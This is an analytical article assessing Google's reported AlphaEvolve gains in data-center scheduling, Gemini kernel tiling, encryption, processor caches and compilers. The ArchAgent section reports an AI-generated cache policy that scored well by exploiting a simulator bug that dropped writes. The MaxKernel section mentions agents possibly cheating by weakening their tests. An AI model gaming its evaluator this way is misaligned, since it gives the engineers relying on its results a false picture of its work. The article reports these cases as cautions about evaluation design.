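They tested these measures on real Google clusters by changing the order in which the scheduler handled jobs. In one cluster, under one form of workload inflation, ordering jobs by arrival or by size worked equally well, with room for about twice the work. Under cluster compaction, the same cluster could shrink to 43% of its original size with jobs ordered by size, but only to 55% with jobs ordered by arrival. Because the size of a gain can depend on the measure, it's hard to say what 0.7% means in machines without knowing which measure Google used.

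Google also doesn't say how the gain was split between ordinary servers and machines with accelerators. The rule has no term for accelerators, so it can't balance them against CPUs and memory. The announcement nevertheless gives the 0.7% as a share of Google's "worldwide compute resources". If that total includes TPUs and GPUs, the gain for ordinary servers may be well above 0.7%; if not, the saving is a smaller part of Google's computing than the phrase suggests. Any estimate of the saving's monetary value depends on which is true.

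Other resources are missing as well. *Multi-resource Packing for Cluster Schedulers* describes Tetris, an earlier scheduler that also takes disk and network use into account. For cloud VMs, Google has a packing method that can consider fast storage along with CPU and memory, and tries to leave gaps in the shapes that future VMs are likely to need. Ling and colleagues still described this as Borg's method in late 2024, after Google had deployed AlphaEvolve's rule. Novikov and colleagues say the rule went to the entire fleet but don't explain how it fits with the method for VMs.

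Recovered capacity may also be worth slightly less than new machines, because jobs on the same machine slow one another down. Verma and colleagues estimated that each additional task on a machine increased the other tasks' processor cycles per instruction by 0.3%. They still found sharing worthwhile, because the slowdown cost much less than separate machines would have.

### How precise is the 0.7%?

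Google gives no error range for the 0.7% figure, and such a small effect is hard to measure in a live system. The amount of work and the number of machines change constantly, so a drop in stranded resources after Google deploys a new rule may have another cause.

Google's research on VMs shows how wide the uncertainty can be. Ling and colleagues tested a scheduling method based on the predicted lifetimes of VMs. In some pools of machines, they applied it to half the machines and compared the two halves. This didn't work for stranding, which they could measure accurately only for a whole pool. They therefore used a statistical model to predict what would have happened in one pool without the change, and compared the prediction with what did happen. They estimated that stranded CPU capacity fell by 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 5.5%.

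An average over the whole fleet should be more precise than a result from one pool. But once every machine follows the new rule, none are left for comparison, unless Google measured the effect during the rollout. Google was also introducing the lifetime-based method for some VMs around the same time, and would have had to separate the two effects wherever both applied. Novikov and colleagues don't describe how they measured the saving. Their evidence makes it likely that the rule saves capacity, but doesn't show whether the saving is closer to 0.5% or 0.9%.

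A rule that improves average performance can also make some cases worse. Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, had a language model write rules for deciding which requests to accept on a busy GPU. The rules they selected for average performance did 29.8% better on average than accepting requests in order of arrival, but worse on 7.5% of the request streams. These rules turned down small requests to save room for larger ones, which wasted capacity when a stream ended early.

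Borg's rule can't turn jobs down, so it can't fail in that way. In a test on VM packing, which is closer to Borg's problem, rules selected for their average performance still beat the existing rule on average across the worst 5% of cases. But in a test on server placement, rules selected this way did worse than the existing rule across the worst 5%. Google has not said how the gain varies between its cells, so some may have gained much more than 0.7% and others may have lost capacity.

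Outsiders can check part of the claim because the formula is public and Google has released a month-long record of jobs in one of its clusters. But that record dates from May 2011, years before Google's first TPU, and outsiders have to guess which rule AlphaEvolve's formula replaced.

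## How did it speed up Gemini's training and the attention operation?

AlphaEvolve sped up one of the kernels used to train Gemini by finding a better rule for tiling, which means splitting a large matrix multiplication into blocks. Google uses this rule in Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve also sped up the attention operation, for a model that serves users, by editing code that a compiler had produced. Google hasn't clearly reported using the edited code.

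### Why block size matters

To calculate one number in the product of two matrices, a chip multiplies each number in a row of the first matrix by the matching number in a column of the second, then adds up the results. The arithmetic is very fast, but the chip first has to move the numbers from its large main memory to a small, fast memory beside the multiplication units. If they arrive too slowly, the units sit idle.

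The product of two 4×4 matrices contains 16 numbers. A chip that calculates these one at a time, without keeping any loaded numbers between calculations, loads a row and a column for each, or 8 numbers each time and 128 in total. If it calculates the product in 2×2 blocks instead, it loads two rows and two columns for each of the four blocks, or 64 numbers in total. Doubling the side of the block therefore halves the amount of loading, while the chip still does the same 64 multiplications.

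The same relationship holds for large matrices. Ironwood, a TPU that Google introduced in 2025, can do 2,307 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and its main memory can supply 7,300 gigabytes a second (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). At full speed, Ironwood would take 0.48 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for multiplying two 8,192×8,192 matrices. The table shows how long it would take to move the data with square blocks of different sizes.

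| Side of block | Data moved | Time to move data | Time for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 17.3 GB | 2.37 ms | 0.48 ms |
| 256 | 8.7 GB | 1.20 ms | 0.48 ms |
| 512 | 4.4 GB | 0.61 ms | 0.48 ms |
| 1,024 | 2.3 GB | 0.31 ms | 0.48 ms |
| 2,048 | 1.2 GB | 0.17 ms | 0.48 ms |

The chip can load data for the next step while it works on the current one, so the slower of the two activities determines how long each step takes. With blocks of 128, the multiplication takes about five times as long as with blocks of 1,024. Blocks of 2,048 are no faster than blocks of 1,024, because the arithmetic is already the slower activity at 1,024.

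Blocks can also be too large. The chip keeps a running total for every number in the block it is calculating, and each total takes four bytes. A 4,096-by-4,096 block would need 64 MiB for these totals. Ironwood has 128 MiB of fast memory divided between two cores, so the totals would fill one core's memory and leave no room for the input.

Matrix shapes also complicate the choice of block size. A matrix with 1,100 rows needs two blocks of 1,024 rows, and 46% of the space in them would be padding. Five blocks of 256 rows would contain only 14% padding but require more loading. Novikov and colleagues list other factors, including the memory that neighboring operations need, extra operations that engineers have merged into the kernel, and details of the compiler's behavior.

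The best block size also varies between chips. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the smallest square block that keeps the multiplication units busy had a side of about 130 on the TPU v2 of 2017, 330 on the TPU v5p of 2023 and 630 on Ironwood. Blocks of 384 would be large enough for a TPU v5p, but on Ironwood they would limit the kernel to about 61% of full speed. Google publishes small test programs that measure a TPU's peak multiplication speed and memory bandwidth, so developers can tell which of the two limits their code.

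### Retuning for every shape or writing a rule

Engineers usually choose block sizes in one of two ways. The first is autotuning, in which a program runs the kernel with many block sizes and keeps the fastest. A block in matrix multiplication has three dimensions, so ten options for each would mean 1,000 combinations. Autotuning can find an excellent setting for one shape, but it has to start again when the shape changes, so a researcher who wants to try a slightly wider layer in a model has to stop and retune.

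The second way is to write a heuristic that calculates the block size from the shape of the matrices. It gives a block size immediately, even for a shape nobody has tried, though the kernel may run slower than it would with the best setting for that shape. Writing a good heuristic takes a detailed understanding of both the kernel and the chip, which is why Novikov and colleagues call it a major engineering bottleneck. Google's experts had written such a heuristic, and Google used AlphaEvolve to look for a better one.

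### How Google tested the tiling rules

Google automatically collected the shapes of the matrices that people multiplied with the kernel. It used half of these shapes to guide the search and kept the other half as held-out data. The evaluator tested each candidate rule by running the kernel on real TPUs with the rule's block sizes and measuring the runtime.

AlphaEvolve could change only how the kernel divided the work, not the underlying multiplication, so Google did not need to prove each candidate correct. Using different blocks can change the order in which numbers are added, and therefore the rounding in the last digits. But a bad rule for dividing the work mostly just makes the kernel slow or requires more fast memory than the chip has, and the timing test reveals both problems.

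The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the expert rule, and Google put the new rule into production. The held-out shapes came from the same users as the rest, so the results on them are good evidence that the rule suits the work Google was doing at the time. They don't show how it would perform on a new chip or on a model with very different layers.

A speedup also depends on how good the old version was. In *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) criticize tests that reward gains over existing software instead of measuring how close a kernel comes to the limits of the hardware. Google gives no such measurement for its kernel. But no kernel can exceed the hardware's limit, so one that became 1.23 times as fast must have been running at no more than about 81% of that limit before. The expert rule must therefore have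 left a good deal of speed unused on many shapes. How much the new rule leaves unused is unknown. A comparison with autotuning would give some idea, but Google doesn't provide one.

The search also saved engineers' time, but Google has given two accounts of how much. In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues write that it replaced several months of dedicated engineering with days of automated experiments, but in the announcement they put the earlier effort at weeks. If the search took five days, it would be about 18 times as fast as three months of work but about four times as fast as three weeks. They don't report the number of engineers, the time spent setting up the search, or the TPU time it used in either account.

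This saving could matter as much as the 23% speedup, because Google releases new chips every year and users get less out of a new TPU until its tiling rules are ready.

### What the 23% and the 1% imply

Gemini's total training time fell by only 1% because the kernel accounts for a small part of it. Amdahl's law, a standard formula in computing, gives the connection. If a component takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then:

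fraction of total time saved = *p* × (1 − 1/*s*)

With *s* = 1.23, the kernel takes 18.7% less time. For that to save 1% of the total training time, *p* must be 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23), or about 5.3%. An infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5.3%, and one twice as fast as the original would have saved 2.7%.

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training, so this kernel, with a share of 5.3%, handles only some of it. Other kernels and ordinary code compiled by XLA presumably handle the rest.

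Google hasn't published the kernel's share, and the estimate changes with how one reads the two percentages.

| Reading of Google's figures | Kernel's share of training time |
|---|---|
| 1.23 times as fast, exactly 1% saved | 5.3% |
| 23% less time in the kernel, exactly 1% saved | 4.3% |
| 1.23 times as fast, 0.5% saved and rounded up | 2.7% |
| 1.23 times as fast, 1.5% saved and rounded down | 8.0% |

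The calculation also assumes the 23% average reflects how much time the kernel spends on each shape. Suppose there were only two shapes, and the new rule made one 46% faster and left the other unchanged, for a simple average of 23%. If the unchanged shape took 90% of the kernel's time, the kernel's total time would fall by only about 3%, and the kernel would have to account for far more than 5.3% of training time to cut training time by 1%.

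Another assumption is that time saved in the kernel shortens the whole run. Thousands of chips exchange data during training, and if a chip finishes its multiplication early but then waits for data from another chip, the run is no shorter. In that case too, the kernel's true share would be higher than the estimate.

Further kernel speedups of the same size would also save less time. After the first change, the kernel would take up about 4.4% of the shorter run, so a second 23% speedup would save about 0.8%. To save much more, Google has to improve other parts of training. If it made everything in the run 1.23 times as fast, training time would fall by 18.7%.

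Some of those other parts don't involve kernels. Jouppi and colleagues report that Google's training of Gemini 2.5, spread over several data centers, had a "goodput" of 93%, a measure of effective progress after subtracting time lost to failures and recovery. Eliminating the remaining 7% loss would have saved more time than reducing this kernel's runtime to zero.

### Editing compiled code for attention

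Attention compares every pair of tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text. For a text of 8,192 tokens, this produces about 67 million scores, and a model repeats the process many times. FlashAttention, a widely used method from 2022, also uses tiling. It works through the scores in blocks that fit in fast memory, so the chip never has to write the full table of scores to main memory.

Google's version of FlashAttention is a kernel written in Pallas, an extension of JAX for programming accelerators. Ordinary JAX code around the kernel prepares its input and processes its output. XLA produces several intermediate representations as it compiles this code into chip instructions.

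For this project, AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate representations directly. They contain decisions that the original code leaves to the compiler, such as when to fetch data and in what order to do calculations. Novikov and colleagues considered the task particularly hard because the compiler had already heavily optimized the code, and because the code's format is meant for debugging rather than editing.

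The researchers chose one transformer configuration that Google used for inference on GPUs. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most language models, and inference means running a finished model to answer requests. Faster inference would make the model cheaper to serve but would not shorten its training. AlphaEvolve tried to reduce the combined running time of the attention kernel and the steps around it. The kernel became 32% faster and the surrounding steps 15% faster.

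These figures can't be added either. If the kernel took 80% of the module's time, for example, the module would be about 1.28 times as fast. Google doesn't give the real proportion, or the module's share of the time needed to answer a request, so readers can't use Amdahl's law to calculate the whole model's saving from the 32%. The announcement gives the kernel's speedup as "up to" 32.5%, which suggests that some measurements were lower.

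Correctness was a greater concern than with tiling, because an edit to compiled code can change what the program calculates. The evaluator ran each candidate and the original code on the same random inputs and compared their answers. Random tests can miss rare faults. For example, 1,000 tests would have only a 0.1% chance of catching a fault that affects one input in a million. Human experts therefore confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, which was practical because they had only one program to check.

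Novikov and colleagues say that the tiling rule is in production but don't say the same of the attention code. They describe the attention result as a demonstration and suggest that engineers could build such improvements into compilers for particular uses. The announcement likewise refers to future savings in computing and energy. Using the edited code directly is impractical because XLA generates new code whenever someone changes the model and recompiles it. Any edit would be lost unless Google stored it or changed the compiler to make the same edit.

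### Faster computation on encrypted data

Google has published much more detail about a later project, in which AlphaEvolve sped up fully homomorphic encryption on TPUs. This kind of encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, so a cloud company could analyze a hospital's records without being able to read them. But calculations take between 100 and 100,000 times as much memory and computation as on unencrypted data.

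*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* covers the encryption schemes TFHE, which encrypts single bits or small integers, and CKKS, which encrypts lists of numbers. The seed programs came from jaxite and CROSS, two libraries that specialists had already optimized for TPUs. Several of those specialists also worked on the AlphaEvolve project, so the baseline was strong.

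The search ran on 100 TPU v5e chips and took less than 24 hours. The evaluator scored each candidate by how long the operation took on the chip. It also gave the language model measurements of how well the candidate used the chip's memory and compute units, which showed where time was being lost. To check a TFHE program, the evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the program, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer. For CKKS, it used a hidden set of encrypted inputs with known results.

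| Operation | Before | After | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFHE bootstrapping | 10 ms | 4 ms | 2.5× |
| CKKS rotation | 4.85 ms | 3.71 ms | 1.31× |
| CKKS multiplication | 6.34 ms | 5.36 ms | 1.18× |

Bootstrapping clears out the random noise that builds up in encrypted data during calculations. AlphaEvolve found three main ways to speed it up:

- It grouped the repetitions of a loop in eights, so that the chip could load shared values once and reuse them. This cut the time from 10 ms to 7.8 ms.
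- It split one large array into two blocks, which let the chip load one while it worked on the other. The time fell to 6.3 ms. One of the four prompts that the researchers wrote had asked for ways to hide memory delays behind computation.
- It removed a step that converted numbers to 8-bit integers. The numbers were whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the 16-bit format in which the chip already held them can represent all of these exactly. This nearly halved the time that remained.

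All of these change how the program uses the chip, as the tiling rule does for Gemini, and none is a new encryption method.

CKKS rotation shifts the positions of numbers in an encrypted list. The researchers attribute its speedup mainly to splitting an array, which reduced one stage from 12% of the total time to 4%, or from about 0.58 ms to 0.15 ms. That accounts for only 38% of the time saved, so other stages must have become faster as well.

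The project also shows how a poorly chosen score can waste a search. The researchers first had AlphaEvolve optimize only polynomial multiplication, but speeding up that step did not speed up the whole operation. They then let it change more of the program and scored each version on the time for complete bootstrapping, which fell from 10 ms to 5.6 ms in that experiment.

The researchers' first correctness test did not cover every entry in a small lookup table, so they rewrote the evaluator to test them all. They still have a person review the best program before it goes into the library, because they know of no automatic way to confirm that the old and new code always give the same result.

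Anyone can inspect the TFHE changes in jaxite's public code and time them on a rented TPU of the same type. The 23% speedup is far harder to verify because it depends on a private kernel and a private collection of matrix shapes. However, the large gain in bootstrapping came from a young specialist field, so it is weak evidence of how much Google's most-used kernels can still be improved.

### Agents that write entire kernels

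A more recent Google paper, *MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), goes beyond choosing block sizes. It describes a separate system of AI agents that plan, write, test and tune complete TPU kernels. The team tested the system with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 50 tasks in *JAXBench* (Reddi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which come partly from the code of openly available models such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3.

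When Wang and colleagues had the model make 100 independent attempts at each of the 50 tasks, without feedback, it produced a working kernel for only 10 of them. With feedback from the compiler and the TPU, and five parallel runs of five rounds each, MaxKernel produced a working kernel for every task. These kernels were on average 1.62 times as fast as XLA's code. That average somewhat overstates the speedup because it counts any kernel slower than XLA's as equally fast, and MaxKernel beat XLA on only 34 tasks.

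Eight of the tasks come with kernels that experts wrote by hand. On average, the experts' kernels were 2.02 times as fast as the reference code and MaxKernel's were 2.32 times as fast, making MaxKernel's about 15% faster than the experts'. This gain is broadly in line with AlphaEvolve's 23%, and outsiders can examine these kernels. Outside Google, *We pointed our automatic agent builder at TPU docs* (Hong, 2026) reports speedups of up to 1.41 times on production TPU kernels, including FlashAttention.

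An agent that writes a whole kernel can cheat or make mistakes in more ways than a rule that only picks block sizes. Wang and colleagues write the tests and lock them before the search begins, so the agents can't make them easier. But to allow for rounding, the tests accept answers that differ slightly from the reference, typically by about 1% and for some tasks by up to 10%. Gemini's engineers would want stronger evidence before using such a kernel in a months-long training run, where small errors could build up.

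### Building quicker tests

As the programs under test become larger, testing takes up more of the search. In October 2026, Shubham Agarwal of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues, many of them at Google, published DuoDiscover, a system designed to ease this bottleneck. AlphaEvolve's evaluator stays the same throughout a search, while DuoDiscover's agents improve the solution together with a quick approximate test of it, which the researchers call a yardstick.

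In *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*, Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026) adapted DuoDiscover to a processor design problem for which a full test takes more than a day. Over about 13 days, their agents tried an estimated 19,800 designs on faster, approximate tests. They sent 1,521 to a more thorough test on a computing cluster, and only 22 went through the full official test. The most useful approximate tests were 3 to 26 times as fast as the cluster test and ranked designs with 77–86% fidelity.

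The agents could freely rewrite their own metrics, but they couldn't change the cluster test or see the official scores. A misleading metric could therefore waste time, but it couldn't cause a bad design to be accepted.

A quick test can mislead if it leaves out the wrong things. Kon and colleagues compared two ways to shorten the official test, using eight published designs. Running every test program for less time kept the designs in nearly the same order, but running fewer programs changed which design came first. Timing a tiling rule on only a few matrix shapes would be a similar mistake, which Google avoided by collecting shapes from the kernel's users.

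Google could not train Gemini once for every candidate tiling rule, so it timed the kernel alone and expected a faster kernel to shorten training. The 1% reduction in training time suggests that it did, but the search never tested candidates for side effects on the rest of the run.

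## What has it changed in chips, compilers and storage?

Google reports that AlphaEvolve has simplified a TPU circuit and improved how Google's Spanner database stores data. Google researchers have also used it to write new rules for processors and compilers. Google has published full papers on the processor and compiler work but only a few sentences on the circuit and Spanner changes. Google's best-documented savings from AI-written code come from ECO, a separate system.

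| Change | Reported result | Published evidence | In use at Google? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded bits removed from a TPU circuit (2025) | No figure | One passage in a paper | Added to a TPU design |
| "Counterintuitive" TPU circuit (2026) | No figure | Quotation in a blog post | Added to a TPU design |
| Rules for processor caches | 5.3% faster | Full paper | Simulation only |
| Compiler rule for copying functions | 8.79% smaller programs | Full paper | Not reported |
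| Rule for merging Spanner's files | 20% less writing per unit of user data | Two sentences in a blog post | Apparently |
| ECO's edits to data center code | Several hundred thousand processor cores saved | Full paper | Yes |

### Removing bits from a TPU circuit

Chip designers describe circuits in a language such as Verilog. Software called a synthesis tool then turns the description into logic gates. Before that step, skilled engineers can spend months rewriting the description by hand to make the circuit smaller, faster or more power-efficient.

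Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an already heavily optimized arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit. The goal was to reduce the circuit's area and power use without changing what it calculates. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits.

Google hasn't published the circuit, but an invented example shows how a bit can be unnecessary. The product of two 4-bit numbers is at most 15 × 15 = 225, which fits in 8 bits. If a designer allows 10 bits for the product, two of them are always zero, but the design still specifies wires and storage for them. If a chip contains thousands of copies of the circuit, each copy has the same waste.

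A manufacturer can't patch a finished chip the way it patches software, so the rewrite had to pass what Novikov and colleagues call "robust verification methods", which the white paper doesn't name. TPU designers also confirmed that the rewrite was correct. A computer can check a circuit with two 8-bit inputs by trying all 65,536 combinations. For larger circuits, engineers often use software that proves two designs equivalent.

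Google added the change to an upcoming TPU, but Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that synthesis tools, which run later in the design process, independently found the same improvement. The finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. AlphaEvolve made the improvement earlier, in code that engineers could read. Google DeepMind (2025) did not mention the synthesis tools in its announcement, and neither it nor Novikov and colleagues reported how much area or power the change saved.

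The May 2026 report by Novikov and colleagues quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next-generation TPUs. It is unclear whether he meant the 2025 edit or a second circuit. A second circuit would fit the word "counterintuitive", which is an odd description of deleting unused bits, and Google Cloud has referred to more efficient TPU circuits in the plural. But Dean was describing how AlphaEvolve "began" work on hardware, which fits the 2025 edit.

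The "upcoming" chip that Google mentioned in May 2025 was probably from the eighth generation of TPUs, since Google had already introduced Ironwood, the seventh. Google announced the eighth generation in April 2026. Dean may have meant the same generation or a later one, and the dates don't show which.

Dean gave no measurements. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* reports that one new chip, the TPU 8i, has 80% better performance per dollar than the previous generation. Google links that gain to large changes, such as a network layout that more than halves the longest route between chips. A change to one arithmetic circuit probably accounts for little of the gain.

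### Processor caches in a simulator

When a processor's cache is full, a rule called a replacement policy determines what to remove. According to the May 2026 report, AlphaEvolve found new cache replacement policies in two days. This result almost certainly comes from *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which describes a two-day search in nearly the same words. The policies are for processor caches, not storage systems, and so far they have run only in a simulator.

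ArchAgent uses AlphaEvolve to write policies for ChampSim, a processor simulator popular with researchers. A policy's score depends on how many instructions the simulated processor completes per clock cycle. The two-day search tested policies on recordings of 11 Google workloads, which Google has made public.

The seed program was Mockingjay, the best published policy on a standard set of benchmark programs. It predicts when the processor will next need each piece of data and removes the piece with the longest predicted wait. On Google's workloads, the simulated processor ran 9.5% slower with Mockingjay than with the simplest common policy, which removes the data that has gone unused the longest.

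AlphaEvolve discarded most of Mockingjay and produced a cache policy close to SHiP, an older policy that learns which instructions tend to load data worth keeping. The new policy adapts sooner because it learns on every cache lookup, while SHiP learns only when the cache removes data.

Compared with the simple policy, SHiP was 2.9% faster and the new policy was 8.2% faster. The reported 5.3% is the difference between these two figures. They are for a processor that also fetches data before a program requests it. Without this prefetching, the difference was 3.1 percentage points.

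The final test used the same 11 workloads as the search, though with longer runs (75 million instructions instead of 20 million), so it doesn't show how well the policy would work on other programs. Part of the gain may reflect how little attention researchers had paid to this kind of workload. On the benchmark programs where Mockingjay was already strong, an 18-day search gained only 0.9%, close to the margin by which Mockingjay had beaten its predecessor. Using estimates from the developers of earlier policies, Gupta and colleagues calculate that ArchAgent made such gains three to five times as fast as those developers had.

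One of ArchAgent's early policies seemed to beat Mockingjay by 3–4%, but it exploited a fault in the simulator, ChampSim. When the processor wrote data, the policy sent the data past the cache, and ChampSim then lost the write, so the simulated memory had less work to do. ChampSim had a check for this, but the researchers had compiled it with settings that removed the check to save time. ChampSim doesn't calculate the programs' results, so the lost writes caused no wrong answers that would have revealed the fault.

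The language models also sometimes exceeded the limit on how much memory a policy could use for its own records, and people had to confirm that the final designs were practical to build. In a follow-up project, *ArchAgent v2*, Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026) automated part of this work by having each candidate report its memory needs and rejecting any over the limit before simulating it. They still checked the final design by hand.

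The follow-up dealt with prefetchers, the circuits that fetch data before the processor needs it. Processors can have one at each of three levels of cache, and a change at one level can undo a gain at another. Gonzalez and colleagues therefore improved the prefetchers one level at a time before searching over all three together. Within two months, the system produced a set of prefetchers 0.3% faster than the winner of a 2026 design contest, in a test that included workloads the search hadn't used.

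The results behind the average varied widely by setting. On a single core with little memory bandwidth, the new design was 4.6% faster than the contest's baseline, compared with 2.6% for the winner. It gained little with several cores, because those simulations were so slow that the researchers left them until the last stage. Data center processors have many cores, so the multi-core result is more relevant to Google's fleet.

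### How Magellan rewrites a compiler

Google can change a compiler faster than a processor because it can rebuild the software and try it the same day. In *Magellan* (2026), Chen, Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to write new rules for LLVM, an open-source compiler that Google uses for much of its code. Their main test was function inlining, in which the compiler replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's code.

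Inlining saves the work of making the call, but the copies can make a program larger. Suppose a function takes 30 instructions and each call to it takes 5:

- If the program calls the function from one place, inlining cuts the total from 35 instructions to 30, because the compiler can delete the original.
- If the program calls it from ten places, inlining raises the total from 80 instructions to 300.
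- If those ten calls use fixed inputs that let the compiler simplify each copy to 4 instructions, the total falls from 80 to 40.

Each choice a compiler makes can affect the others, and finding the best combination for a large program would take far too long. Compilers therefore rely on heuristics, and engineers have been refining LLVM's for decades.

Magellan divides the search for a better heuristic between a language model and a tuner:

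1. Gemini writes a rule in C++ but leaves certain numbers adjustable, such as how large a function may be.
2. Magellan builds a compiler that contains the rule, compiles a real program with it and measures the result.
3. Vizier, Google's tuning software, tries other values for the numbers while the rule stays the same.
4. AlphaEvolve receives the best score and uses the more promising rules to start the next round.

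Before applying the rule, LLVM checks whether it can inline the call without changing what the program does. A bad rule can therefore make a program larger or slower, but not incorrect. Borg's feasibility check similarly limits the harm a bad scheduling rule can do.

### Smaller programs

In the first experiment, Magellan searched for an inlining rule that would make one of Google's internal search applications as small as possible. It started from a rule that never inlined anything. After a day and a half, without using the tuner, it had a rule that made the application 5.23% smaller than LLVM's own rule did. When Gemini could use only 38 measurements that engineers had chosen earlier for a neural network, the search improved faster at first but stopped at 4.27%.

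With the tuner trying ten sets of numbers for each rule, Magellan passed 5% in about five hours. The share of invalid candidates also fell, from over 65% to 13%, but this can be explained mostly by how candidates are counted, even if Gemini made as many mistakes as before. Once a rule compiles, all ten versions of it usually work, so each success counts ten times. If Gemini still failed 65% of the time and each failure counted once, the invalid share would be about 16%, close to the reported 13%. The tuner helps by getting more tests out of each working rule.

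Chen and colleagues then tested the best rule on versions of the application from four different months. The savings stayed between 5.75% and 5.95%. The average saving across more than ten other production programs was 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for a neural network that Google already used for the same decisions.

The results on other programs are good evidence that the rule isn't specific to the search application. They don't show that AlphaEvolve is better than neural networks, because the difference is small and Google had trained the network about two years earlier and hadn't updated it since.

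As with Borg's scheduling rule, the new inlining rule's main advantage over a neural network is that engineers can read it. It has 143 lines of code, while LLVM's hand-written rule has 2,115. It always inlines very small functions. It also inlines functions of up to 150 instructions if the program calls them from only one place, and it favors functions that don't change anything in memory, because the compiler can often simplify the inlined copies.

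Comparing the rules by length is not entirely fair, since LLVM's rule has to serve programs built for speed as well as for size. Chen and colleagues say it is unclear whether a rule that handled both would stay so short. The new rule also contains code that has no effect. It gives one bonus for constant inputs and a smaller one for undefined inputs, but LLVM treats undefined values as constants, so the smaller bonus never applies. An engineer who spots such a line can delete it.

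### Faster programs

Running speed was a harder target than program size because running time varies between runs, and measuring it requires running the program as well as compiling it. Chen and colleagues used Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, as the test program. They compiled Clang with each candidate rule and measured how fast it ran. The baseline already used data on which parts of Clang run most often.

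| Model | Starting rule | Best result compared with LLVM's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Never inline | 2.4% slower |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Never inline | No faster |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Best rule from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61% faster |

The first search stalled after 60 rounds, with the tuner trying 40 sets of numbers in each round. The second ran for 100 rounds, or about a week. Only the third search, in which the newer model started from the older model's work, beat LLVM's rule. That result is also relevant to whether AlphaEvolve's gains can compound.

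The winning rule shows how the model and the tuner divided the work. Gemini decided what the rule should consider and suggested a value and a range for each number. The tuner then changed most of the numbers substantially, including these four:

| Number in the rule | Gemini's value | Allowed range | Tuned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic size limit | 60 | 10–200 | 200 |
| Bonus for each constant input | 40 | 0–100 | 68 |
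| Bonus for each loop around the call | 40 | 0–100 | 12 |
| Multiplier for frequent calls | 3 | 1–10 | 10 |

A function with 500 simple instructions that qualifies for none of the bonuses is over the basic limit of 200, so the compiler normally does not inline it. If the call is frequent, the limit rises to 2,000 and the compiler does inline it. With the tuned numbers, a call is frequent if it runs more than once for every eight runs of the function that contains it. Two of the tuned values are at the top of their ranges, so a search with wider ranges might find an even faster rule.

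The 0.61% is much less certain than the size results. Chen and colleagues give no error range for it and don't report the rule's effect on any program except Clang. In *Magellan*, their slides for an October 2025 developers' meeting, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2025) reported an earlier search that started 33% slower than LLVM's rule and finished only 0.2% slower. They don't explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro later stalled at 2.4%, though the test conditions may have changed.

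### Register allocation and XLA

Chen and colleagues also tried Magellan on register allocation. Registers are the few storage slots a processor can reach fastest, and the compiler decides which values to keep in them. LLVM uses a complicated formula to prioritize these values. AlphaEvolve replaced it with a constant, which gives every value the same priority, so the compiler takes them in the order they arrive.

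A large search workload ran 0.15% slower with the constant than with LLVM's formula, which Chen and colleagues count as a match. The result could still be useful, since it suggests that engineers could replace a complicated formula with a constant and lose almost no speed, at least for this workload.

The tests most relevant to AI training involved XLA, the compiler that prepares Gemini's code for TPUs. One concerned graph rewriting, which replaces a calculation with an equivalent that takes less work. For example, rewriting *a* × *b* + *a* × *c* as *a* × (*b* + *c*) saves one multiplication. A large model has so many equivalent forms that the compiler needs a heuristic to choose among them. Magellan's heuristic reduced the estimated work by 7% compared with hand-written ones, but this figure is not a measurement of running time.

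The other test was automatic sharding, which divides a model's calculations among many chips while limiting memory use and communication. Magellan used five public problems from a Google contest for its search and 20 private ones for the final test. The 2025 slides ranked it fourth against the contest's 20 teams. According to the later paper, its performance after a week of searching was comparable to that of the top entries.

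Neither XLA result came from a test of the complete compiler. A plan that is estimated to be better could still run slowly if the estimates are wrong, so these experiments don't yet show any saving in Gemini's training beyond the 1% from the faster kernel.

### What "storage footprint" means

The nearly 9% cut in "the storage footprint of software" in the May 2026 report almost certainly refers to the size of program files. The report doesn't name Magellan as the source, but the figure fits Magellan's 8.79%, and the report's acknowledgments include several of Magellan's developers.

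The 9% reduction is in the size of program code. Smaller programs are most useful on phones, where they download faster and leave more room for other things. InfoQ shortened the phrase to "storage footprint" and put the figure in the same sentence as the Spanner result, which could suggest that Google's databases take up 9% less space. That would save far more space, because data centers store much more data than program code.

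Google would also save less than the 9% by adopting the rule everywhere, because it already uses neural networks to make inlining decisions for Chrome on Android and some other products. If a program would be 100 megabytes with LLVM's rule, the average results imply 91.5 megabytes with the network and 91.2 with Magellan's rule, so replacing the network would shrink the program by only about 0.3%. Chen and colleagues describe the new code as ready for production but don't say that Google has deployed it.

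### Fewer writes in Spanner

According to the May 2026 report, AlphaEvolve reduced Spanner's write amplification by 20% by changing the rules for compaction. Spanner uses a log-structured merge tree, which collects new records in memory and then writes them to disk as sorted files. Compaction merges these files into larger ones in the background. Each merge writes the same data again, so the disk writes more data than users asked it to store. Write amplification is the ratio between the two amounts. The report names the method but doesn't describe an experiment.

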